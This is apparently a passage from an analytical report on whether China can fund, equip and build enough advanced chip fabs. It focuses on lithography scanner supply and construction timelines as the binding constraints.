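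Money can also ease the shortage of tools. In August 2026, AMEC announced it would spend 3.5 billion yuan ($520 million) on a second factory phase at Lingang for etchers and measuring and inspection equipment, according to Yicai's *China's AMEC to Invest USD520 Million to Boost Chip Equipment Capacity* (2026). A fab without EUV needs more of these machines. Even if they are slower than foreign ones, a government that wants the output can afford the extra few billion dollars per fab.

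Scanners are the exception. Mark Li, an analyst at Bernstein Research, told Nikkei that China's toolmakers had made meaningful progress except in lithography. The reference fab needs about 53 immersion scanners, and five more fabs would need 265, or about two years of production at ASML's full 2026 capacity. ASML would have to turn away other customers to supply that many by 2030, and it would need export licences to ship them.

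Construction time limits the first goal even if money and tools are available. In October 2025, Hua Hong founded the company for its third phase in Wuxi, according to 每日经济新闻, and ChinaTechNews gives December 2027 as the target for completion and production. That is 26 months for a fab with an established process. If a 5nm-class fab were started in December 2026 and took as long, it would begin production in February 2029, a year after the latest date Nikkei's sources gave for reaching 100,000 wafers. To meet that date, China must rely on buildings that are already finished or under construction.

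The bank UBS is more optimistic. Its industry contacts said earlier that China was aiming for 150,000 to 160,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2027. That target, like the bank's estimate for 2025, may include 22nm and 28nm lines, which are easier to equip.

For one fab, the evidence suggests that tools and time are tighter limits than money. SMIC and its usual investors could raise $26 billion over several years, but they could not be sure of getting 53 scanners. Five more fabs would also be short of money, at least until the government commits far more than it has so far. Even if China committed the $130 billion, the supply of scanners would still limit how many of the fabs could open.
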